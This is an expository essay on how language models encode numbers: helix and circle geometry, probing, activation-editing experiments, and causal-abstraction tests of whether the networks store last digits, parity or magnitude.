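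The ripples can also appear without waves as a starting point. In a simulation, Gurnee and colleagues placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with forces that pulled each point towards its six nearest neighbours on either side and pushed it away from all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve with the same kind of ringing. In three dimensions, the curve looked like the seam of a baseball. They point out that other researchers have found this shape both for a cyclic variable, the hue of colours, and for a non-cyclic one, the years of the twentieth century.

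Even a circle can appear without a cyclic variable. The researchers grouped Claude 3.5 Haiku's token embeddings by the number of characters in each token, from 1 to 14. The averages formed a circular pattern in the first two principal components, although token length does not wrap around from 14 to 1. The shape can also change while the variable stays the same. From one early layer to the next, the ringing becomes more pronounced, and this extra curvature reflects a more precise estimate of the same character count.

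### Which parts of the curve are in use?

The line-breaking model also contains a good example of a structure that meets Shea's condition. To detect when a line is nearly full, the model has to compare the current character count with the usual line width. It represents the width on a similar curve, at the tokens that mark line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe for each count and each width, then examined what one attention head does to the directions these probes found.

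An attention head multiplies the activation at the current position by one matrix and the activations at earlier positions by another, then attends most to positions where the results align. Before these multiplications, a count is most similar to the width of the same value, but the cosine similarity is only about 0.25 (1 would mean they point the same way). Afterwards, a count aligns almost perfectly with a width slightly larger than itself, so the head attends to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. A randomly chosen head from the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

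The same two matrices work for lines of any width, because they slide the whole curve along itself by a fixed amount. A one-dimensional code would not allow this, because the head would have to multiply the count by the width, and that product keeps growing as the count rises instead of peaking near the end of the line. Even with the curve, one head isn't enough, because it would respond similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads that slide the curve by different amounts.

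Here a reader responds to the relation between two activations, and that relation matches how much room is left, which is important for the task. This is much better evidence of what the curve encodes than the resemblance to a helix. It supports the interpretation that position along the curve represents a number of characters, because a fixed step along the curve works as a fixed number of characters wherever it starts.

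The ripples, by contrast, produce faint, unwanted matches between counts and widths that are far apart. The attention calculation largely suppresses these matches when it turns similarity scores into weights. A researcher who took the turns of the curve to represent a repeating quantity would therefore be assigning meaning to something that is only interference in this calculation.

The waves may still be useful to the model. A single matrix can slide a curve built from sines and cosines along itself by rotating each sine-cosine pair. Most tightly bent curves can't be shifted this way. Gurnee and colleagues found that sines and cosines explain at most 10% less of the variance in the character-count curve than the same number of principal components, which explain the maximum possible for that number of directions. A good Fourier fit can therefore indicate a code that is easy to shift, whether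 or not the encoded quantity repeats.

### What this means for the number helix

The number helix is not simply a curve for size, because packing can't explain all of it. When a model packs an ordinary quantity into a few dimensions, it keeps the slowest waves, such as those that go around once or twice over the whole range. Packing would not produce isolated peaks at periods as short as 2, 5 and 10 while leaving 3 and 4 much weaker. Something must make numbers with the same last digit more alike than their sizes would suggest, even if the cause is only how often people write them.

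The period-100 circle is less secure, because a gently bent curve for size is a slow trend, and slow trends add strength at long periods. In a model whose code doesn't change at 100, fitting the numbers 0 to 199 could help separate the two explanations. A bend that results from packing should stretch to cover the new range, whereas a code for position within the hundred should still repeat after 100.

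The activations for whole numbers also don't determine what the curve does between them. A wave that advances a tenth of a turn from 37 to 38 reaches the same point as one that goes nine-tenths of a turn the other way. The smooth helix in a plot is the simplest curve through the points, and only testing inputs such as 37.5 could show whether the model's activations follow it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* acknowledges this kind of assumption, describing the word "manifold" as partly a convention and partly a hope.

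The geometry offers one clue about whether a model stores the last digit as a single variable or as parity and the residue mod 5. The transformer that Fu and colleagues trained scored 85 for last digits but only 64 for residues mod 5. One probe identified the last digit of 87% of numbers, while another identified the residue mod 5 of only 71%. This is surprising at first, because the last digit determines the residue mod 5.

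A circle of ten digits would explain why the probe for the residue mod 5 did worse than the probe for the last digit. The digits 2 and 7 have the same residue mod 5 but sit opposite each other on the circle, so a weighted sum that gives one a higher score gives the other a lower score. A probe for single digits doesn't have this problem. If the model had stored the residue mod 5 clearly in a separate component, the mod 5 probe should have done at least as well as the last-digit probe. The shape therefore supports the reading that this small transformer encodes a single ten-valued digit.

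That conclusion doesn't extend to the larger models. GPT-2 scored 98.5 for residues mod 5 and 99.9 for last digits, and Llama-3-8B scored 100 for both. A linear probe can recover either variable almost perfectly from these models' embeddings, so the arrangement of the points gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

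## Can changing the activations show which variable the network uses?

Decoding and geometry leave several interpretations of the helix open, so another approach is to study the parts of the network that use it. Use-based theories hold that what a state represents depends on how later processes use it. If every later process uses only the number's parity from an activation, then on these theories the activation represents parity, even if a probe could recover other properties.

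*Representation in large language models* illustrates the idea with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about which ink the printer had available, but someone navigating with the map doesn't use that information, so the map doesn't represent the ink.

Mallory points out in *Representation in LLMs* that a medium can vary in many ways while the operations that use it respond to only a few of them. For example, the fitted helix has nine coordinates, but one later part of the network may depend on two of them and another part on a third. In principle, changing one coordinate and measuring the effect on the output can reveal these dependencies.

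### Harding's three conditions

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), turns this idea into a set of tests. Harding starts with a task, such as answering addition problems, and the activations that the network produces for all of the task's inputs. These activations represent a property if they meet three conditions:

- **Information:** they carry information about the property.
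- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for one of the activations to get the property wrong.

A successful probe satisfies the first condition. To test the second, a researcher makes the activation less informative about the property and checks that the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, a model that no longer has information about whether a subject is singular or plural should divide its probability between "is" and "are". If it switched to "was", its performance might also drop, but this wouldn't show that it had been using the distinction between singular and plural.

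The test for misrepresentation starts from a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers 37 + 5 with 47. If correcting only the parity in the activation for 37 changes the answer to 42, the activation had misrepresented 37 as even.

These tests work only if an edit changes the chosen property and leaves the others alone. We don't know exactly how the readers extract a property, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. Let h be the original activation and h′ the edited one. Let g be a probe for the property under test and k a probe for some other property. An edit that removes information has to satisfy:

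H(g(h′)) > H(g(h))

D(k(h) ‖ k(h′)) ≈ 0

H is entropy, which measures how uncertain a probe's prediction is. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. The first line requires every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for a reader to become less certain about the property. The second requires probes for all other properties to give nearly the same predictions as before.

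The second requirement is very hard to meet for numbers, because a number's last digit determines its parity. Harding accepts that researchers can check only a limited list of properties and will have to tolerate small changes in some of them. Harding adds that if no edit can change one property without changing another, there may be no fact about which of the two the activations represent.

The third condition is more controversial. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for its own purposes, since its test of use already checks whether behaviour gets worse as the representation becomes less accurate. *Representation in large language models* objects that a system can fail with an accurate representation or succeed with an inaccurate one. Someone who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, and a driver who stays on the highways can manage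 with a map that is wrong about everything else. This is a good reason not to infer from a wrong answer that the activation is wrong, since the later layers may have caused the error. But Harding's test partly allows for this, because it counts an activation as wrong only if correcting it improves the answer.

### Turning one of 37's circles

Suppose that we take the activation for 37 and turn only its period-10 circle by half a turn. The angle goes from 252° to 72°, which is the position for numbers that end in 2. Nothing else changes:

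| Component | Before | After | What a reader of this component alone would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | Position 37 | Position 37 | About 37 |
| Period 100 | 133.2° | 133.2° | About 37 |
| Period 10 | 252° | 72° | A last digit of 2 |
| Period 5 | 144° | 144° | A remainder of 2 on division by 5 |
| Period 2 | 180° | 180° | Odd |

No whole number fits all five rows, because every number that ends in 2 is even. After the edit, we could prompt the model for the number's last digit, whether it is even, and whether it is larger than 50. If the model outputs 2 as the last digit but classifies the number as odd, the two answers depend on different components. If it classifies the number as even, it probably computes parity from the last digit, which favours a single ten-valued variable.

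The result is harder to predict when the model has to give one number, as in "37 + 0 =". Suppose that later layers score each possible answer by comparing its position on each circle with the edited activation, using the cosine of the angle between them, and then add the four cosines:

| Possible answer | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 2 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
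| 32 or 42 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | 1.95 |
| 33 or 41 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.97 | 3.09 |

The model would answer 33 or 41, because both are odd and only one away from a number that ends in 2. If parity had less than about 0.43 times the weight of each other component, the answer would be 32 or 42 instead. If the readers ignored the period-10 circle, the answer would stay at 37. A real network may combine the components differently, but the calculation shows that an answer that narrowly misses the target can be informative.

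Whether this edit meets Harding's requirement to leave other properties alone depends on what the readers can compute. A linear probe can't get parity from a perfect circle of ten digits, so it must use the period-2 component and would still predict "odd", but a more flexible probe could compute parity from the period-10 circle and would now predict "even".

### Replacing an activation with a fitted curve

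Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix as a whole. They patched GPT-J's activation for the first number in a sum, using the helix formula's approximation in place of the saved activation. The patched run therefore lacked anything the formula leaves out. They measured how much the patch raised the model's raw score for the answer to the original sum, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts.

For comparison, they also inserted the complete activation, the circles without the line, an approximation based on PCA, and a polynomial with terms up to a⁹. The polynomial describes a smooth curve with no repeating part. The table gives each method's score at the layer where it worked best:

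| Task | Complete activation | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5, for even a | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

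On addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the complete activation, and the polynomial had 37%. This is strong evidence against the reading that GPT-J adds numbers using only a smooth code for size. It also rules out the periodic components being an unused by-product of how often people write each number. Adding the line to the circles raised the score by only 0.38, but size may still matter, because the period-100 circle also gives the size of a number below 100.

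The helix did worse than PCA on division, multiplication and solving the equation. To solve the equation, GPT-J only has to repeat the number a, yet the helix had just 68% of the full effect, so the model must use something besides the helix to identify the number. On division by 5, where the answer depends mostly on size, the polynomial did as well as the helix. These results suggest that GPT-J uses different parts of the activation for different tasks.

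The parity results may not show that the model uses a parity variable, even though the helix did better than the complete activation. The polynomial also reached 0.88, and a polynomial of this degree can change direction at most eight times, so it can't alternate between odd and even across a hundred numbers. The measure may explain this result, because it includes only the rise in the score for the right answer. A patch that raised the scores for both "0" and "1" would also do well. The difference between those two scores would be a better measure.

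When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to the numbers in a random order, patching it in had no useful effect, so a nine-term formula can't produce these results by itself. The helix also beat PCA on numbers left out of the fit. Removing the helix's directions from the activation hurt addition about as much as removing the whole activation. The part of activation space that contains the helix is therefore close to both sufficient and necessary for addition in GPT-J.

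They take their results to suggest that they have found the correct variables for addition. The results support a weaker conclusion, because a patch inserts a list of numbers and has the same effect whatever researchers call them. If u is the last digit of a, the cosine of 2πa/10 equals the cosine of 2πu/10, and the same substitution works for the other waves of periods 2, 5 and 10. We could therefore rewrite six of the formula's nine entries in terms of the last digit without changing the helix's score of 7.21. The patch shows that these directions carry what the model needs for addition, but it doesn't determine whether to call their content "last digit" or "parity and the residue mod 5".

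The neurons that read from the helix give more evidence about its parts. About 4,600 of GPT-J's neurons, or 1%, are enough to solve 80% of the addition problems when the others are fixed at their average values. The inputs to these neurons rise and fall as the sum increases, most commonly with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When the researchers replaced the inputs with waves fitted to them, the model kept about 75% of its performance. Some neurons respond mainly to one period, but like the neuron groups in Llama-3.1-8B, they could be parts of a computation for a whole digit.

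The evidence for this method of addition is weaker in Llama-3.1-8B. The helix works well for the numbers being added, but a helix for their sum has less effect at the end of the prompt than in GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified method.

### Flipping one decimal digit

Levy and Geva made an edit much like the half-turn of 37's period-10 circle. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts of the form "x + 0 =", with x from 0 to 999, which the model would normally answer by repeating x. At layer 3, they reversed the activation along the two directions of one of their digit probes. This moves a point to the opposite side of the circle, which should change the digit by 5. For example, flipping the tens digit of 375 should give 325.

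They counted a result as exact if the chosen digit changed by 5 and the others stayed the same. They also counted near misses, such as an answer in which the chosen digit was off by one from its target:

| Digit flipped | Exact | Close |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

A random number would be exactly right 0.1% of the time, and a comparable edit along a line for size was right less than 1% of the time. The digit directions therefore affect the answer in a specific way, which is hard to explain if the model uses only a line. Near misses are weaker evidence for the hundreds than for the units. About a fifth of the numbers from 0 to 999 lie within 100 of a typical target, so 47% for the hundreds is less impressive than 50% for the units.

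Editing the tens digit doesn't show whether the activation changes in steps or smoothly. Half a turn on a tens-digit circle changes 37 to 87 by replacing the 3 with an 8, and half a turn on a smooth circle of period 100 gives the same result by adding 50. A successful edit is evidence that the model uses one of these circles, but it doesn't show which.

The edit to the units digit may reveal something about parity. If the close results include the exact ones, about 35% of the answers missed the target by 1. The target is 5 away from the original number, so these answers all have the same parity as the original. The calculation for 37 predicts such misses if the edit rotates the period-10 circle but leaves a separate parity component unchanged.

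Ordinary noise could also cause errors of 1, but it would usually make the target more common than either of its neighbours. Here the neighbours averaged about 17% each and the target 15%. The difference is too small to show that the model uses a separate parity component. Editing the period-2 component as well would be a good test, since it should turn many of the near misses into exact hits if the model does use one.

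Most of the edits still failed to produce the intended number. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may have other representations of the number, or that some information may have moved to later positions in the prompt before layer 3. Either would weaken an edit even if the digit reading is correct. The results support the claim that Llama uses the digit directions, but not that it uses only those.

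### Swapping groups of neurons

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) edited the later computation instead of the activation for a single number. They looked for neurons that distinguish sums by the digits in one place. For example, 154 + 635 and 137 + 611 both require adding 1 and 6 in the hundreds place, so a neuron that handles the hundreds should respond similarly to both. They identified one group of neurons for each place: units, tens and hundreds.

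They then ran the model on one sum and replaced one group's activity with the same group's activity from another sum. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. When they transferred only the units group from the second sum to the first, the model answered 573, which combines the 57 from 578 with the 3 from 773.

In Llama 3 8B, the swap produced the intended combination in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates were lower in Llama 3 70B, at 24%, 15% and 33.5%. In OLMo 2 7B they were 44%, 54% and 51.5%.

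These results count against the view that the model computes the answer only as a size. If the swap had moved the answer part of the way from 578 towards 773, the result would have been a number in between, such as 640, but 573 is outside that range. The separation between digits isn't perfect, though. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the units group added 31 percentage points to the probability of the intended answer, but it also added 11 points to the probability of an answer with both the units and tens digits from the other sum.

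The 573 example doesn't show whether the units digit is one variable or two. Changing parity alone would also turn 578 into 573, because 8 and 3 have the same residue mod 5. Other pairs don't have this coincidence, but every swap transferred the whole units group, so the swaps can't separate the effect of parity from that of the residue mod 5.

Baeumel and colleagues also found a neuron in the units group that responds to whether the result is even, and one in the hundreds group that responds to results from 900 to 999. They suggest that such neurons may each do part of the computation for a digit, although the parity neuron would also fit a separate parity variable. Swapping only the parity neurons could help distinguish these explanations. If parity is a separate variable, the swap should change the last digit by 5 whenever the two sums differ in parity.

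In a further experiment on carrying, the researchers transferred the units group from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 is 12, to 347 + 231. If the group encoded the full total of 12, the model should have answered 582, with a 2 in the units place and a 1 carried to the tens. Instead, the probability of 572 rose most. The units group therefore seems to supply only the last digit of the total. The carry probably comes from a separate mechanism, although another part of the model could also have computed it before the swap.

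All of these swaps happen at the end of the prompt, where the model computes its answer. They are good evidence that the model builds the answer in decimal parts, but only indirect evidence about the activation for 37, because a model could start with a code for size and convert it into digits during the calculation.

### An effect where the pattern is weak

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* edited activations to test size instead of digits. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the logarithmic pattern in the distances between activations is strongest around layer 23. If a strong geometric pattern were a reliable sign that the network uses a variable, edits to size should have their largest effect around that layer.

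The study trained a probe to find a direction that predicts the logarithm of a number, then moved activations along that direction by different amounts. The model had to choose the larger of two quantities written in different ways, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Edits in ten random directions served as controls.

At layer 5, where the pattern is weaker, moving along the size direction changed the probability of the model's choice by an average of 2.8 percentage points, 4.07 times as much as moving along a random direction. At layer 23, the ratio was only 1.22. The difference between layers was smaller in Mistral, with ratios of 2.85 at layer 13 and 2.29 at layer 22, where its pattern is strongest.

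The result at layer 5 is evidence that Llama uses some information about size when it compares quantities, so a reading that includes only digits or residues seems incomplete. The result doesn't show whether the scale is logarithmic or linear, because a direction that increases with the logarithm of a number also increases with the number itself. The effect was also small.

The result at layer 23 shows that a clear geometric pattern isn't enough to establish that the network uses it, though the network may still do so. The probe had 4,096 adjustable weights and only 26 different numbers to learn from, so many directions would have fitted the data perfectly, and the network may use a different one from the one the probe found. It may also combine several directions in a way that an edit along one line doesn't affect.

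The layer at which an activation is edited could matter too. Baeumel and colleagues found that information about the numbers in a sum reaches the end of the prompt at around layer 15 or 16 in Llama 3 8B. If the timing is similar for comparisons, editing a number's own activation at layer 23 would be too late to affect most of the components that use it.

### Activations that never occur naturally

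All the more precise edits face the same objection. No odd number ends in 2, so the network has probably never produced an activation like the edited one for 37. Its response might reflect a malfunction rather than how it normally uses its activations. Harding raises a version of this worry, noting that an edit can move an activation far from its usual values and that the strange effects can grow as they pass through later layers.

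Researchers can avoid the problem by replacing one number's activation with another's, since both occur naturally, but this changes several properties at once. For some pairs of properties, no choice of numbers can isolate one change. For example, two whole numbers whose last digits differ by 5 always differ in parity, so only an unnatural edit can shift the last-digit component by 5 and keep the parity component fixed.

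The edited activation also isn't equally unusual for every reader. A neuron that responds only to the period-10 circle receives the same input from the edited 37 as from 32 or 42, so its input is ordinary. The combination is new only for readers that use the period-10 circle together with other components, and one reason for making the edit is to find out whether such readers exist.

To reduce the risk of a misleading result, Harding suggests making the smallest edit that works, comparing it with random edits of the same size, and checking how it changes the model's prediction at each later layer instead of only at the end. Turning the period-10 circle a little at a time would also help. A sudden change to meaningless output would suggest a malfunction, whereas a steady shift from 7 through the neighbouring digits would suggest that the model uses the circle.

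Successful edits are also stronger evidence than failed ones. Random damage would rarely change 377 to exactly 372, so even a 15% success rate is good evidence that the readers use something close to the edited directions. An edit could fail because the proposed variable is wrong, the edited activation was too unusual, or the model had another copy of the information.

Even a successful edit may affect only one use of a representation. Chalmers discusses an experiment in which researchers altered a middle layer of GPT-J so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Similarly, rotating 37 on the period-10 circle might change the model's answer to "37 + 0 =" but not its answer when asked for the last digit. This would be evidence about how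 the model adds, but it wouldn't show that the circle is its general representation of last digits.

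## Could more than one description pass every test?

Even if one description of the helix predicted the result of every possible intervention on a model's number activations, another description might predict them all too. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and the statistical model's assumptions allow only one value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to neural networks, defining an explanation as identifiable if no other explanation meets the same standard.

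Hypotheses that no available test can tell apart form an equivalence class. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two iron filings, one magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them reveals no difference, but a magnet does. An equivalence class therefore depends on which tests are allowed. No input can distinguish "the last digit" from "parity and the residue mod 5", but an intervention on part of an activation might.

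### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The test has four steps:

1. Write down the algorithm, with a name for each variable it computes between input and output.
2. Choose a map that redescribes the network's activations in new coordinates and assigns some of these coordinates to each variable. The map has to be reversible, so that edited coordinates can be turned back into an activation.
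3. Pick two inputs, a base and a source. Run the algorithm on the base, but give one variable the value it has for the source. Make the same swap in the network, using the coordinates assigned to that variable.
4. Check whether the two outputs match, and repeat for many pairs of inputs.

The share of pairs that match is called interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers usually use a computer to search for the map with the highest accuracy, then test it on new pairs. The choice of map matters because agreement under interventions doesn't by itself establish where in the network each variable is, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out.

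### Two ways to compute a last digit

One algorithm for the last digit of a sum adds the two numbers mod 10. Another adds them mod 2 and mod 5 separately and then combines the two residues. For 37 + 5 = 42, the mod-10 algorithm holds a 2, while the two-residue algorithm holds "even" and a remainder of 2. For 16 + 13 = 29, they hold a 9, and "odd" and a remainder of 4. The table gives the last digit that each algorithm predicts when part of the second sum replaces the same part of the first:

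| What is copied from 16 + 13 into 37 + 5 | Adding mod 10 | Adding mod 2 and mod 5 separately |
|---|---|---|
| The whole digit | 9 | 9 |
| Parity alone | No such variable | 7 |
| The residue mod 5 alone | No such variable | 4 |

Copying the whole digit can't separate the algorithms, and neither can copying one residue when the two sums share the other residue. For example, 42 and 47 have the same residue mod 5, so copying only the parity from 47 to 42 gives a last digit of 7, just as copying the whole digit would. Only 40 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits differ in both residues.

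A more demanding test takes the two residues from different sums. If the parity comes from 29 and the residue mod 5 comes from 38, the answer to 37 + 5 should end in 3, which is not the last digit of any of the three sums. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends changing several variables at once because single swaps can miss how variables interact.

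If these swaps worked, they would support the two-residue algorithm without refuting the mod-10 one. Causal abstraction allows several low-level variables to be grouped into one, and parity and the residue mod 5 together determine the residue mod 10. The mod-10 algorithm would still be a correct but less detailed description. The dispute is over whether the more detailed description is also true.

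Whether more than one description passes can depend on which maps the tests allow. In the small multiplication model studied by Bai and colleagues, the digits lie on a pentagonal prism whose long axis separates even from odd, so a linear map can swap parity alone. But no linear map can do this if the digits lie in order around a perfect circle, where even and odd digits alternate.

A curved map can always stretch and bend a plane so that ten points on a circle land on a grid of two rows and five columns. The even digits go in one row and the odd digits in the other, with a column for each residue mod 5. Copying only the row from an odd digit turns a 2 into a 7, and reversing the distortion gives the model's ordinary activation for 7. The description with a separate parity variable therefore passes every parity swap, even though the network stores the digit on a single circle.

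The same trick works however the digits are placed on the grid. If we ignore the order of the rows and columns, there are 10!/(2! × 5!) = 15,120 ways to split ten digits into a two-valued variable and a five-valued one. Most of these variables have no arithmetic meaning, but they all pass as long as the algorithm includes a table for turning each pair of values back into a digit.

### Counting explanations in a tiny network

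Méloux and colleagues chose networks small enough for them to search the possible explanations extensively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

An initial search found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543.

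They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and searching for places in the network that matched them. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree, because Méloux and colleagues count an algorithm found in two places as two explanations. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, apart from small random noise, so there are few swaps on which an algorithm could fail. But the two algorithms compute different intermediate variables, and the swaps didn't eliminate either.

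When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, although the reduction was no longer significant beyond four gates. This gives some hope of narrowing the possible readings of the number helix, since a language model uses the same number activations for many tasks.

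### When the map can be anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The proof's main other assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, every output can be reached from every layer, and the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

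The idea behind the proof resembles the distorted circle. Each input has its own activation, so the map can in effect look up which input produced a given activation. It can then send each swapped activation to one that produces whatever output the algorithm requires, so the match with the algorithm comes entirely from the map.

The experiments also used networks that can't do the task. Given a sentence like "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order in which the names appear. When the map was flexible, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. These models hadn't learned anything about names, so the success must come from the map.

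In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) compare this theorem to arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that loose definitions of computation make it trivial for a physical system to implement a computation. They also show how redescribing a system changes what counts as a swap. For example, a circuit might judge whether two pairs of objects are both matched or both mismatched by storing whether each pair matches, then comparing the two results. Another circuit might store the final answer and whether the first pair matches, but use only the answer in later steps.

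A reversible map turns the second circuit's variables into the first's, because the answer and the note together determine whether the second pair matches. But to change "the first pair matches" in the second circuit, we would have to alter how it computes the answer, not just replace a stored value. Geiger and colleagues are still inclined to say the second circuit implements the algorithm, since it allows the right kind of control, but they say that not every implementation gives a good explanation.

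### Allowing only linear maps

The obvious remedy is to ban maps that bend the activation space. This would rule out the distorted grid but still allow circles, since a linear map can pick out the plane that contains the period-10 circle and swap both coordinates together.

A reasonable argument for this restriction is that the weighted sums in later layers can easily read a variable that a linear map can isolate. In experiments by Sutter, Minder and colleagues, the scores of linear maps also followed the model's progress during training more closely than those of flexible maps, which were almost perfect from the start. The researchers found this suggestive but couldn't give a formal reason to prefer linear maps. But small recurrent networks, at least, can store sequences in a way that no linear map can untangle.

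Linear maps can also make a variable that the network doesn't use appear to control its answer. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen when an activation has two unrelated directions. Suppose the position along one direction, x, differs between two kinds of input, and the position along the other, y, shifts the answer. A linear map can describe the activation by x and y − kx, where k is a constant. Replacing x with its value from another input while holding y − kx fixed changes y by k times the change in x. The change in y alters the answer, so x appears to control it.

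They found such a case in Llama-3.1-8B. When 27 + 64 is the base and 18 + 11 is the source, copying only the carry value from the source into the base should change the answer from 91 to 81, because 8 + 1 produces no carry. A linear map in two dimensions passed such tests. But when they removed both dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of two-digit sums right, compared with 99.1% before. They could also use the same carry signal to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which should not work if the map had found the model's own carry.

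The small drop in accuracy is good evidence against this candidate for the carry, though it doesn't prove that the two dimensions were unused, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. A parity variable for the number helix should have to pass the same test. If the model still gets the last digits of sums right after the variable is removed, successful parity swaps would be much weaker evidence for it.

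### Testing the map on new inputs

A map that has memorised its training examples should fail on new ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names, and it failed on sentences with another. Geiger and colleagues make such generalisation central to explanation. For example, if we explain a child's ability to compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by an algorithm that represents sameness, we should expect the child to manage pairs of arrows too.

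Testing on new numbers doesn't always help, however. A map fitted to the numbers from 0 to 49 was fitted to all ten last digits, so the 15,120 arbitrary splits would work just as well from 50 to 99. A better test would leave every number that ends in 7 out of the fitting. On a regular prism, the other nine digits determine the parity axis and the pentagon, and therefore where 7 should be. With an arbitrary distortion of a circle, there is no reason to expect 7 to land in the right cell.

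### Claiming only what the tests establish

Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers state which equivalence class their evidence supports and ask whether that class is precise enough for the task. Knowing which group of directions carries a concept may be enough to steer a model's behaviour, but researchers may need to identify each variable separately to edit one item of knowledge without disturbing others.

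For the helix, swapping whole digits could support the claim that certain directions carry the last digit, but not a claim about how those directions divide it. The first claim would be enough to change 37 into 34, but changing only the number's parity would require the second. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed, although this depended on how they interpreted common verbs such as "encodes".

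Rival descriptions can also turn out to be versions of one algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two ways in which small networks add numbers on a circle. The "clock" adds the two angles, while the "pizza" averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. With ten points, 3 + 5 and 1 + 7 reach the same point in the clock, but their averages are on opposite sides of the circle's centre, so the intermediate steps differ. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless describes both as forms of one more abstract algorithm, in which groups of neurons each narrow down the answer and their combined output selects it.

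Further assumptions can shrink an equivalence class. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) consider a ball on a field, whose position we could give by two distances along the sides or by a distance and an angle from a fixed point. They argue that underlying factors should affect the data in directions at right angles to one another, and that every combination of their values should be possible. They prove that, under these and some technical conditions, the factors can be recovered, apart from their order and a reversible relabelling of each factor's own values.

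The proof concerns continuous quantities, so it applies to digits only by analogy. All ten combinations of parity and residue mod 5 can occur, but some combinations of parity and last digit can't, such as an even number ending in 7. Assuming that a network's variables must be independent in this way would therefore favour the pair of residues over separate variables for parity and the whole digit, but this argument gives no support to the residues if the assumption is in doubt.

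### Is simplicity evidence?

We can't choose the simplest description without deciding how to measure simplicity. The mod-10 algorithm has one variable, while the algorithm that uses mod 2 and mod 5 has two. But if a network had to store its addition rules as tables, the mod-10 algorithm would need 100 entries and the other would need 39 (4 for mod 2, 25 for mod 5 and 10 to combine the results). Méloux and colleagues also doubt that we should reject an entirely different explanation because it uses one more neuron, and in their experiments neither simplicity nor sparsity narrowed the explanations to one.

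Simplicity also bears on the disjunction problem. Suppose a network treats 37 as even and gets every other number right. The variable "parity, except that 37 counts as even" matches the network perfectly, so under that description the network makes no mistake. To call its treatment of 37 an error, we have to prefer ordinary parity even though it fits slightly worse. Geiger and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for this preference. The larger system might treat the result as an error and tend to correct it, or simpler algorithms might predict new behaviour better.

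Brevity can be tied to facts about the network. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks trained to combine permutations, which earlier researchers had explained in two conflicting ways. They judged an explanation by whether it led to a short proof of a minimum accuracy for the network. For permutations of five objects, their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and did so three times faster than checking every input. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. This standard is better than elegance because a simple but false explanation can't produce a valid guarantee of high accuracy, although two true explanations might do equally well.

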